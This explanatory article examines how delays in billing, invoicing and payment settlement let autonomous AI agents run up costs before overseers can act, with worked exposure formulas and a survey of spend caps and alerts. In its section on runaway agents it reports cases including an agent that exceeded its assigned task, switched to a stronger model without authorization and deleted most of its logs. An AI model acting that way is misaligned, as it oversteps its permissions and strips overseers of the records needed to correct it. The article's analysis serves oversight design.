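# Feedback latency between autonomous agents' actions and their observable consequences

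## What is feedback latency in an agent's work?

Feedback latency is the time between an agent's action and when the agent or its overseer can see the consequence. An agent here means a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions without anyone approving each one. The overseer is the person, team or automated check that can stop, correct or retrain the agent. Software has cut the time it takes to act, but the wait for results is mostly unchanged. An agent can place an order, start a server or publish a page within seconds, while the supplier's invoice, the cloud provider's bill or the customer's complaint still arrives hours or months later.

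An imaginary company lets an agent buy its spare parts. The agent works 24 hours a day and places 40 orders an hour. Invoices appear the next day.

### The timeline of one order

On Monday at 10:00 the agent decides to buy twelve filters. It orders twelve boxes because it has missed that the supplier recently began selling the filters in boxes of ten. Customers can cancel for free until 10:30. This is the order's commitment point, the moment after which nobody can cancel the action at little cost. The effect comes at 14:00, when the warehouse ships the boxes and the company owes the money. A record of the effect, the invoice, reaches the accounts system at 10:00 on Tuesday. Detection comes at 13:00, when a clerk opens the invoice and notices the quantity. The clerk has no authority to suspend the agent and has to find a manager who does. The response comes at 14:00, when the manager suspends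 it.

The delays add up to 28 hours: half an hour from decision to commitment, three and a half hours until the effect, 20 until the record, three until detection and one until the response. Feedback latency covers only the first 24 hours, because from 10:00 on Tuesday anyone who looked could have seen the consequence. The full 28 hours are the exposure window, the time from an action to the moment when someone who has seen its effect can stop further actions like it. Exposure is the harm or cost that can build up in that window. In this case, the agent places another 1,120 orders. If one in twenty repeats the mistake with the boxes, and each mistake costs $60, the company loses a further $3,360 before the manager acts.

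The delay is a sum, so it matters which part the company tries to cut. A clerk who opened every invoice on arrival would reduce the window to 25 hours, or 1,000 orders. Invoices issued at the moment of shipping would reduce it to eight hours, or 320 orders, but the accounts department can't make that change. A reduction that large requires either a change at the supplier or a surrogate, meaning an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome because it predicts it. The company could, for instance, estimate each day's spending from the agent's own order log, but here the estimate would be wrong because the log contains the agent's mistake of listing twelve filters at the price of one. The supplier's order confirmation, which shows a total, would be a better surrogate.

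Detecting errors depends on attention, which fades when most of what people check is fine. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. An agent that gets nineteen orders in twenty right could easily make a clerk complacent. An automatic comparison of invoices with stock needs would not depend on the clerk's attention.

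The last hour, between detection and response, passes because the clerk lacks the authority to act, and the remedy is to give the clerk the switch. A spend cap takes people out of both stages because it stops further use when recorded spending reaches a limit, whereas an alert only reports. But a cap works from the same record as the clerk, so it would still act on invoices for goods shipped twenty hours earlier. Cloud bills can also lag behind the use they charge for.

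By contrast, the company may want to lengthen the half hour before the commitment point. A pre-commitment hold is a deliberate pause between the agent's decision and the commitment point, during which someone can check the action and cancel it. The hold delays the nineteen good orders along with the bad one. The company can do less between commitment and effect. The boxes stay in a warehouse until 14:00, and a phone call might still stop them, for a fee.

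### Clock time, further actions and time to reverse

Describing a delay in clock time, as in "the bill is a day late," leaves out how many more actions the agent takes during that day and how much time remains to reverse the mistaken action once somebody notices it.

The number of further actions is the agent's pace multiplied by the length of the window. If *r* is the number of actions per hour, *W* the window in hours, *p* the share of actions that repeat the fault and *c* the cost of each fault, then the expected exposure is *c* × *p* × *r* × *W*. For the filters that is 60 × 0.05 × 40 × 28, the $3,360 above. Now hold the delay at one day, suppose that every action repeats a $5 mistake, and change only the pace:

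| Pace of the agent | Further actions in 24 hours | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0 | $0 |
| One an hour | 24 | $120 |
| 40 an hour | 960 | $4,800 |
| One a second | 86,400 | $432,000 |

The agent that acts weekly gets each result six days before its next action, so it effectively has no delay. The agent that acts every second would still make 60 mistakes if the company cut its delay to one minute. Running ten copies of an agent in parallel has the same effect as making one copy ten times faster.

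This arithmetic suits small mistakes that repeat. It doesn't help with a weekly agent that sends a year's rent to the wrong account, since the whole loss comes from one action. The useful measure in that case is the time left to reverse the action, which is the deadline for reversal minus the time of detection. Free cancellation of the filter order ended at 10:30 on Monday, so the clerk who notices at 13:00 on Tuesday is more than 26 hours too late. If the supplier also accepts returns for 30 days, the clerk still has nearly 29 days to send the order back. A return for a refund is a compensating action, a later action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, although someone must still pay for postage. Some payments reach finality, the legal or technical state in which nobody can revoke them, and after that the money comes back only if the recipient sends it.

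### Learning from late results

An agent may also learn from its results, in which case the delay affects the agent as well as the people watching it. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what happened, and adjusts itself to collect higher rewards in future. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy. For the purchasing agent, the policy would turn stock levels and price lists into orders, and the reward might be the money an order saves against the budget.

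Training usually aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow an action, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after *k* further actions has a weight of γ to the power *k*. A $100 saving that arrives 960 orders later adds less than a cent to the return if γ is 0.99, and about $38 if γ is 0.999. Discounting is normally applied per action, not per hour, so a delayed reward's weight also depends on how often the agent acts. For an agent that acts once a week, a result that arrives a day after the action keeps its full weight.

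Late results are of two kinds, delayed feedback and delayed reward, which call for different treatment. Delayed feedback is a result that clearly belongs to a given action but arrives late. An invoice, for example, carries an order number, so the learner can match it to the order that caused it. If the invoice arrives a day later, the agent places 960 more orders before its policy is corrected. Delayed reward arises after many further actions, so its cause is unclear. (A loss counts as a negative reward.) Suppose a production line stops at the end of the month because a bearing has failed. The loss follows some 28,800 orders and has no order number on it. The agent may have bought a poor bearing, or a good one and too little grease, or the mechanic may have been at fault. Working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome, and by how much, is called credit assignment. Faster bookkeeping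 shortens delayed feedback but does not help determine which actions led to the bearing's failure.

Slow feedback already seems to affect which skills AI models learn. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

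### Why the delay matters more now

Agents can now take on much longer jobs than they could two years ago. The usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model at the time had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months. Models then began to exceed the range that the test could measure reliably. From May 2026, METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,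 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, that update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says it should not be read as the time an agent runs by itself. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour job, two working days for a person, in an afternoon, well before the next day's invoices arrive.

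The trend looks more reliable than any single figure in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples do not mean equal progress. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In January, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. Visual computer use includes the work of a purchasing agent that has to click through a supplier's website.

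METR's time horizons have a more basic limit as evidence about feedback latency. The tasks are mostly self-contained, and a program can score the result when the agent finishes. A long horizon therefore indicates skill at long tasks with prompt feedback, but not how a model copes when feedback comes a month later.

The best figures on how long people leave agents alone are some months old. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted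 the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

Watching an agent work suits programming, where a failed test shows up almost at once. It would not have helped with the filters, because nothing looked wrong until Tuesday. Another Anthropic finding, that only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, is not very reassuring either. Anthropic's own model judged each action separately, and an order that anyone can cancel at 10:05 may no longer be cancellable at 10:35. The 0.8% also amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

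Passi and Singh list four things that an overseer needs: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and intervention in time. They note that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. The manager in the example had a pause button throughout, but could not see the problem until the first invoice arrived, after 960 orders had gone through. The learner's difficulty comes later and remains even after the consequences are visible. When the production line stops at the end of the month, the agent still cannot tell which of 28,800 orders caused the loss.

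## How much can an agent spend before the bill shows it?

In the filter example, one order in twenty was wrong. An agent that is stuck in a loop, or has misjudged a whole job, wastes money on every action, so the share of faulty actions drops out of the arithmetic. What remains is

exposure = *r* × *c* × *W*

where *r* and *W* are again the actions per hour and the window in hours, and *c* is now the cost of each action. Multiplying *r* by *c* gives the spending rate in dollars per hour, often the only figure that anyone can work out after an incident, by dividing the bill by the time. An agent that makes 100 calls an hour to a paid service at 10 cents a call spends $10 an hour. If its overseer needs eight hours to notice and stop it, the exposure is $80.

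This assumes a steady pace, but many agents can start copies of themselves or launch further tasks that also spend. Suppose the $10 agent starts *a* copies an hour, and the copies don't copy themselves. After *t* hours about 1 + *at* of them are running, and adding up their spending over the window gives

exposure = *r* × *c* × (*W* + *aW*²/2)

If the copies make copies too, so that their number doubles every *d* hours, the sum is

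exposure = *r* × *c* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*W*/*d*) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. For the $10 agent, with one new copy an hour or a doubling every hour, the results are:

| Window | No copies | One new copy an hour | Number doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $40 | $120 | $216 |
| 8 hours | $80 | $400 | $3,680 |
| 12 hours | $120 | $840 | $59,100 |

Shortening the window from eight hours to four halves a single agent's exposure, but cuts total exposure by 94% if the number of copies doubles every hour. Account quotas eventually stop this growth. If at most 20 copies can run at once, the eight-hour exposure stays below 20 copies × $10 per hour × 8 hours, or $1,600.

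The window also varies, because most overseers check at intervals. If a check runs every *T* hours and trouble can start at any moment, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything between zero and *T*, and averages *T*/2. The window also includes processing time, which is the time the data takes to reach the check plus the time somebody takes to act on it. The full window therefore averages *T*/2 plus processing time, and can be as long as *T* plus processing time. For an agent that multiplies, calculating exposure from the average wait gives too low a figure, because long waits cost far more than short ones save. With hourly doubling and a check every eight hours, exposure averages about $650 over all possible starting moments, three times the $216 for a wait of exactly four hours.

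### From a running server to an alert

Suppose an agent starts a cloud server on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS measures what the server uses, such as hours of running time and gigabytes sent, and stores each quantity in a usage record with the account and resource type. A pricing program calculates the charge by multiplying each quantity by its unit price and applying discounts and credits. The charge then enters the account's billing data, which AWS refreshes at least once a day.

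AWS Budgets compares an account's total spending with a threshold the customer chooses. AWS updates the budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and sends an email if the total has crossed the threshold. Someone then has to read the email, find the resource responsible and shut it down, which may take anywhere from ten minutes to a weekend.

AWS warns customers that they may incur further costs beyond the threshold before the notice reaches them. Its two statements about timing suggest that figures update about every eight hours at best and once a day at worst. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) also puts the lag in Cost Explorer, AWS's spending dashboard, at up to 24 hours.

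AWS sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If ordinary spending triggers a monthly alert on the 25th, that alert won't fire again when an agent starts overspending on the 27th. Alerts can also use forecast costs, but a forecast needs about five weeks of usage data, so an account opened last week for an experiment won't get forecast-based alerts.

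AWS customers can attach an automatic action to a budget, such as a policy that denies the account any new resources, so that no person has to step in. The action still has to wait for the budget update, and it can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Many accounts use auto scaling, which keeps a set number of servers running. If a budget action stops one of those servers, auto scaling restarts or replaces it unless a second action removes the permission to do so.

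Google has shortened the wait by using rougher figures. In March 2026 it introduced spend caps for the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its Gemini models. The caps have a delay of about 10 minutes, and the customer pays for whatever the program uses in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google gets this speed by estimating costs at list price, before savings and credits. The exact costs usually take up to a day to appear, and sometimes longer. If Google has no quick estimate for a service, the cap waits for the ordinary cost data. Google Cloud doesn't specify the delay in minutes for its wider set of caps, and warns only that enforcement isn't instantaneous.

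When an agent starts a server on AWS, the activity log, CloudTrail, records the command within minutes, but the server's cost appears about a day later, according to InfoQ. An overseer who sets an alarm on the command is therefore alerted most of a day earlier than one who sets it on the bill. The log entry doesn't include a price, so the overseer has to decide in advance which commands look expensive.

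### What runaway agents have cost

The best-documented case is a small one from DN42, a hobby network whose members practice the routing methods used on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes it from the members' side. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked to join DN42 to build an index of the network, and said its user had set a deadline for the following week. Its operator had given it full access to an AWS account. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers to spread the traffic, for a job that members thought a $5-a-month server could do. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created a duplicate of the whole installation.

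The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. According to InfoQ, the operator discovered the problem through the charge on their card.

Spread evenly over 24 hours, $6,531 is about $272 an hour. At that rate, the agent spends $2,180 to $3,270 between AWS budget updates. If trouble starts at a random moment, the average wait for an update is half as long, so the agent spends $1,090 to $1,630, plus whatever it spends while its usage is still turning into charges. A 10-minute lag would cost about $45.

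The assumption of even spending is probably wrong, because the agent kept duplicating its servers. If it had added them at a steady pace from nothing, the spending rate would have risen in a straight line, with a quarter of the money spent in the first 12 hours and the rest, about $4,900, in the last 12. Even a slow alert is worth having when spending grows this way. If an email had arrived after 12 hours and the operator had acted on it at once, it would have prevented three quarters of the bill, compared with half at a steady rate.

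Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes an accounting agent that no budget email would have caught. A global financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. Churchill does not say how anyone noticed.

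The loop made about four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. At $50,000 an hour, more than $8,300 in charges would accumulate during a 10-minute lag, more than the DN42 agent's whole bill. If the loop had continued for the eight hours between two AWS budget updates, it would have cost $400,000.

Cross (2026) describes a third case in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*. On July 10, 2026, an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, turned a single prompt into 826 tasks and used an estimated $78,000 worth of model time before anyone noticed. The prompt had asked for a check of a user interface, but the agent also worked on servers, login systems and a software release, and switched to a more powerful model without authorization. There were no spend caps or alerts, and the agent deleted most of its logs. This evidence is weaker than that for DN42 because the cost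 is an estimate and Cross is reporting at second hand. If the figures are roughly right, the tasks averaged only about $94 each, so a reviewer who looked at them one by one might not have been alarmed by the price of any of them.

In Amazon's own case, the delay had little to do with billing data. The company spent $1.8 million on a failed project that was supposed to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to connect product listings with author details, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) cites internal Amazon metrics showing that the project went 860% over budget. Nobody noticed the overrun for nearly five months. *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a second project that went $541,000 over budget.

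An overshoot of 860% implies a budget of about $188,000. If spending was even over the five months, the project spent about $12,000 a day, or $500 an hour, less than twice the rate of the hobbyist's agent. At that rate it would have passed its budget after about 16 days. A one-day billing lag is less than 1% of five months, so faster data would hardly have helped. Constantin also points out that Amazon sells cost-control tools to its cloud customers. The project lacked someone who looked at the figures and had a reason to act on them, much like the clerk and the manager in the filter example.

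Thefts of API keys, the passwords programs use to call paid services, also show how long spending can go unnoticed, though they don't show how agents behave. METR had a key stolen, and about $600,000 of use went unnoticed for weeks. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers used its stolen keys to run Claude models, according to InfoQ. At $583 an hour, the thieves would have passed a $100 alert threshold in about 10 minutes and could have spent another $4,700 to $7,000 before the next budget update. Google has seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in a day on stolen access to AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026). That is over $4,100 an hour, or nearly $700 in 10 minutes, and an agent with the same key and quota could in principle spend as fast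 by accident.

### What each kind of limit bounds

Alerts, rate limits, spend caps and prepaid balances act on different parts of the exposure formula. An alert can shorten the window, but only if someone responds. A rate limit restricts *r*, the number of actions in a given time. A spend cap ends the window automatically, limiting the total to the cap plus the spending rate times the lag. A prepaid balance stops the service when the money the customer paid in beforehand runs out. The table shows how much the results can differ at the accounting agent's spending rate, taken as 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each. The limits are invented, and the last column assumes that the loop runs for eight hours without anyone stepping in.

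| Control | What it bounds | Spending in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Nothing | $400,000 |
| Rate limit of 10 calls a minute | Calls per minute | $16,000 |
| Spend cap of $5,000 with a 10-minute lag | The total, except for spending during the lag | $13,300 |
| The same cap and rate limit together | The total and the overshoot | $5,330 |
| Prepaid balance of $5,000 | The total | $5,000 |

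The agent would reach the $5,000 cap after six minutes and spend another $8,300 before the cap took effect. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their absolute limit, but an agent this fast needs a much larger margin. A company that could afford to lose $10,000 at most would have to set the cap at about $1,670. The rate limit fixes this, because an agent that makes only 10 calls a minute can't spend much in 10 minutes. Without the cap, though, the rate limit would only slow the loss, and at $2,000 an hour the agent would still spend $48,000 in a day.

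Rate limits also don't cap the cost of each action. Stephen and Babar report that Google limits requests per minute, requests per day, and tokens per minute (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word), none of which is a sum of money. An agent that moves to a more expensive model, as the Codex agent may have done, can stay within the same limits and spend several times as much. The remedy is to restrict which models or servers the agent may use. InfoQ reports that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, recommends blocking expensive server types because an agent that can start only small servers can do less damage. This would have kept the DN42 agent from using 48-processor machines, though it would not have prevented the duplicates.

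Google Cloud offers spend caps for only four services: the Gemini API, a platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' code on demand. Each cap applies to one service in one project. When a cap takes effect, requests already under way still finish, and the customer pays for them. Servers and storage that are already running stay on and keep adding charges. These caps suit an agent that makes thousands of model calls, but an agent that rents servers, as the DN42 agent did, would do most of its spending outside them. Changing or lifting a cap requires a separate permission, which a careful overseer would withhold from the agent.

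Prepaid balances limit spending most reliably, provided that the service checks the balance before doing the work and the customer has turned off automatic top-ups. With automatic top-ups, the real limit is the one on the customer's card. If the provider deducts usage late, the balance has the same lag as a spend cap, and the contract determines who pays for the overshoot. Google also sets an account-wide monthly maximum for each Gemini API customer. This maximum can change because Google automatically moves customers to higher tiers as their use grows and their payment history lengthens, so a customer who wants a fixed limit still has to set one.

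A company can avoid the billing lag by keeping its own count of the agent's spending. Churchill argues for a limit that a program checks before every paid call. The program works out the most that the next call could cost, adds this to a running total, and refuses the call if the total would exceed the limit. It then stops the agent and notifies a person. The count will be wrong if the prices are wrong, as they were in the filter company's order log, which priced twelve boxes the same as twelve filters.

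A single count of spending must also cover the agent and everything it starts. If each of the Codex agent's 826 tasks had its own $100 limit, together they could have spent $82,600, more than the estimated bill. With a shared limit of $1,000, the agent would have had to stop after about ten tasks of average cost. The money for each call must also be reserved before the call goes out. Otherwise, hundreds of tasks can check the same remaining balance at once and all proceed as if it were enough.

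### The cost of a mistaken stop

A hard stop can interrupt legitimate work. Once a Google spend cap takes effect, it blocks all new use of that service in the project until the end of the month unless someone lifts it. This happens whether the spending came from a looping agent or from a customer-service program handling a busy week. After the cap is lifted, the service may need up to an hour to recover. The cap then stays inactive for the rest of the month unless the customer raises the amount, so an operator who lifts it in a hurry may be left without one. Because Google estimates costs at list price, a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap loses the service after spending $800.

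A stop is worth having if it is right often enough. Suppose that a justified stop saves $8,000 and a mistaken one costs $2,000 in lost business. Stops then pay for themselves if more than one in five is justified. This threshold depends on how fast the agent spends money. For the accounting agent, a few minutes of delay cost thousands of dollars, so the company could tolerate many false stops. For a job that spends $2 an hour, an email is enough, because the job spends less than $50 even if the overseer takes all day to answer.

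On July 17, 2026, AWS customers saw estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion because of a unit pricing error in Cost Explorer, according to *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026). *AWS billing goes haywire* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a highest figure of $7.8 trillion. One customer, who had a single storage folder untouched since 2023 and normally paid about five cents a month, woke up to a string of billing alerts and a running total of $2.5 billion, according to *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026).

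These figures were estimates, and customers who had set up only alerts suffered little more than a stressful morning. But the error was large enough to set off alerts, so an automatic shutdown tied to the same figures could have taken down a customer's working servers over charges that did not exist. Google's caps also rely on estimated prices, so a similar mistake there could pause a service directly. A shorter lag does not prevent this kind of error, and may make its effects worse by leaving less time to correct the price before the service stops.

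The error was in the price, so usage figures could have helped catch it. AWS also lets customers set budgets in units of use, such as hours or gigabytes, and a usage budget for the untouched folder should not have triggered an alert. A company could therefore stop an agent automatically only when cost and usage jump together, and send an alert when only one does. An agent that switches to a more expensive model without increasing its usage would then trigger only the alert, so the company would still need to restrict which models the agent can call.

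## What does payment settlement show about delay and reversal?

Many payments, like cloud bills, take time to process, but banks and regulators also add delays on purpose so that someone can stop a mistaken or fraudulent payment or get the money back. The rules behind these delays also apply when an agent pays for things, though most of them assume that a person initiated the payment.

A payment goes through up to four stages. In authorization, the payer's bank agrees to pay. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out who owes what. In settlement, money moves between the banks. The last stage is finality, after which nobody can revoke the payment. Finality comes at settlement in some systems and months later in others.

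### One order, paid by card and by instant transfer

Suppose the purchasing agent buys $600 worth of filters with the company's credit card. At 10:00 on Monday, the supplier's website sends the card details through the card network to the bank that issued the card. Within a second or two, the bank checks the available credit, looks for signs of fraud and approves the payment. The bank has set aside $600 of the company's credit, but no money has moved yet. If the company cancels before 10:30, the supplier can release the credit at almost no cost.

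The warehouse ships the boxes at 14:00, and that evening the supplier submits the sale for clearing with the rest of the day's sales. The network adds up what the banks owe one another. If one bank owes another $100 million and the second owes the first $97 million, only $3 million has to move. Settlement usually follows on the next business day, and the supplier receives the $600, less a fee, within a few days.

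The supplier can still lose the $600 if the company disputes the payment two months later. The card's issuer can take the money back through the network, which is called a chargeback, and the supplier's bank recovers it from the supplier. The supplier can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record.

Now suppose the agent pays through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service. The company's bank checks the order and sends it to FedNow, which passes it to the supplier's bank. That bank accepts the order, the Federal Reserve moves $600 from one bank's account to the other's, and the supplier can spend the money. All four stages finish within seconds.

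The clerk opens the invoice at 13:00 on Tuesday and notices the mistake, whichever way the agent paid. The company still has weeks to dispute a card payment, if it has grounds, but its bank can only ask for the return of an instant transfer, which the supplier can refuse.

### How long the payer has

In the US, federal law and the card networks' rules set the main settlement and reversal periods for cards. Nacha, an industry body, writes the rules for ACH, the network that carries direct debits and payroll. The Federal Reserve sets the terms for FedNow, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the stock exchanges set the terms for share trades.

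| Payment | When money moves | When it is final | How long the payer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Usually one to three business days after the sale | For the seller, when the dispute periods have run out | Consumers have 60 days from the first statement that shows the error, by law; Visa and Mastercard usually allow 120 days |
| ACH debit | The same or the next banking day | When the return periods have run out | For unauthorized debits, 60 days after settlement on a consumer's account and two banking days on a company's |
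| Instant transfer (FedNow) | Within seconds | At settlement | No right to reverse; consumers can claim unauthorized transfers from their own bank for 60 days after the statement |
| Share trade | The next business day | At settlement, though the trade binds both sides at once | 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel a trade at a clearly mistaken price |

Some card disputes can start much later. For a service booked in advance, such as a flight, Visa counts the 120 days from the date the customer expected the service, with a limit of 540 days after the payment.

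Companies get less protection than consumers. The legal right to dispute credit card charges within 60 days doesn't cover business purchases, so the filter company would depend on the card network's rules and its contract with the bank. For ACH debits, the company has two banking days to dispute an unauthorized charge. If the clerk checked the account once a week, the company would miss that deadline for about three unauthorized debits in five.

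The main lesson is that slow settlement leaves time to cancel a payment, while fast settlement removes that time without making fraud visible any sooner. Someone who has sent money to a fake investment scheme finds out when the promised profit fails to appear or a relative starts asking questions, and faster settlement doesn't make either happen earlier. If the victim realizes after six hours, the bank may still be able to pull back a transfer that is waiting for an end-of-day batch, but an instant transfer will already have settled.

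The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) reports that most fraud in India's fast payment systems now involves victims who are deceived into authorizing the payment themselves. The money moves before they realize they have been deceived, and attempts to recover it are slow and often fail. Reported cases rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. Speed may not be the main cause of this rise, since the number of digital payments in India grew 38-fold over a decade.

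Slow settlement helps only if a rule lets someone cancel a transaction before it settles. Share trades take a day to settle, but they bind both sides as soon as they are made. On August 1, 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, traded for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Settlement took three business days at the time, but the delay did little to help Knight because the exchanges canceled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

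A fast payment can also come with a long period for claims if a third party covers the loss. Since October 2024, British consumers tricked into making a bank transfer have had 13 months to claim the money back from their bank, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The transfer itself stays final, so the banks reimburse the victim with their own money unless they can recover it from the fraudster. This gives the banks a reason to stop suspect payments before they go through.

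### Why slow settlement is risky too

One side may go bankrupt before a payment settles. The classic case is Herstatt, a German bank that regulators closed on June 26, 1974. Its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day in exchange for dollars, but the dollar payments in New York had not yet gone out, so the partners had to claim their dollars from the failed bank.

The sum at risk is roughly the value of a day's business multiplied by the number of days until settlement. Suppose the purchasing agent's 960 orders a day all go to one supplier and average $100. If the supplier gives the company 30 days to pay its invoices, the company owes about $2.9 million at any time, and the supplier could lose all of it if the company failed. With card payments that settle in two days, the amount outstanding is $192,000. With instant transfers it is zero, but the company then bears the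 risk because it pays before it receives the goods. Securities markets avoid the problem by exchanging shares and money simultaneously, which is hard to do with goods that have to be shipped.

US share trading gives some idea of what a shorter wait is worth. A clearinghouse stands between buyers and sellers, and its members deposit money in a fund in case one of them fails before settlement. After the United States cut settlement time from two business days to one in May 2024, the fund shrank by about $3 billion, or 23%, according to DTCC, which owns the clearinghouse.

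Long dispute periods create a similar risk for card payments. If an airline sells July flights in January and fails in May, its bank has to fund the chargebacks. Banks protect themselves by holding back part of a risky seller's income, sometimes for months. The buyer's right to reverse a payment is therefore a cost to honest sellers. A selling agent that treats every card payment as settled income will overestimate what it has earned. Recent payment records also make poor training data for fraud detection, because some of the fraud in them has not been discovered yet.

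### The delays that regulators have put back

Britain lets banks delay only payments that they have reason to suspect. Since October 30, 2024, a bank has been able to hold a suspect payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The conditions are in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer lies behind the order. If the order arrives on a Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its grounds and until the end of Thursday to decide. (The Indian paper gives the British limit as 72 hours, perhaps because the ordinary deadline was already the end of the next business day and the new rules added three more.)

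An unusual payment justifies inquiries but is not suspicious in itself, since honest customers make unusual payments too. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must pay as soon as it establishes that it should. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, notes that banks therefore cannot use the power to delay whole categories of payments. The power also doesn't cover international payments, card payments or other payments that the recipient initiates.

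A bank that holds a payment must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this, and must cover any resulting interest or late fees. The payer bears any wider losses. If a supplier withheld the filters until the money arrived and a production line stopped in the meantime, the bank would owe the late fee but nothing for the lost production.

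According to the Reserve Bank of India, Singapore's banks must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new payee, whether or not anyone suspects fraud. During that time the bank may suspend or limit payments out of the account. The bank doesn't have to judge individual payments, but the rule also delays honest customers, such as those who set up banking on a new phone.

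In April 2026, India's central bank proposed a broader measure that would impose a one-hour lag on transfers of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100) from individuals and small businesses. The payer's bank would debit the account provisionally, and the payer could cancel for any reason within the hour. If the payment looked suspicious, the bank would explain why and ask the payer to confirm it. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and checks would be exempt.

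The threshold came from fraud reports. Transactions above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the value. If those shares held for 2025, the average case above the threshold was worth about ₹179,000 and the average case below it about ₹2,200. Delaying only the larger payments would cover nearly all the money in reported fraud cases while leaving small payments instant, but only if payers don't split large payments. An agent could send ₹179,000 as 18 payments of just under ₹10,000 each, and none would be delayed.

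The Indian paper's main argument for the lag is that fraudsters use urgency and constant pressure to leave victims no time to think, and an hour's delay could interrupt that pressure. The lag would also give banks more time to detect fraud, and visible protection might reassure new users. However, banks would have to rebuild their systems to queue and cancel payments, the lag would conflict with the purpose of instant payments, and customers might not understand why only some payments are delayed.

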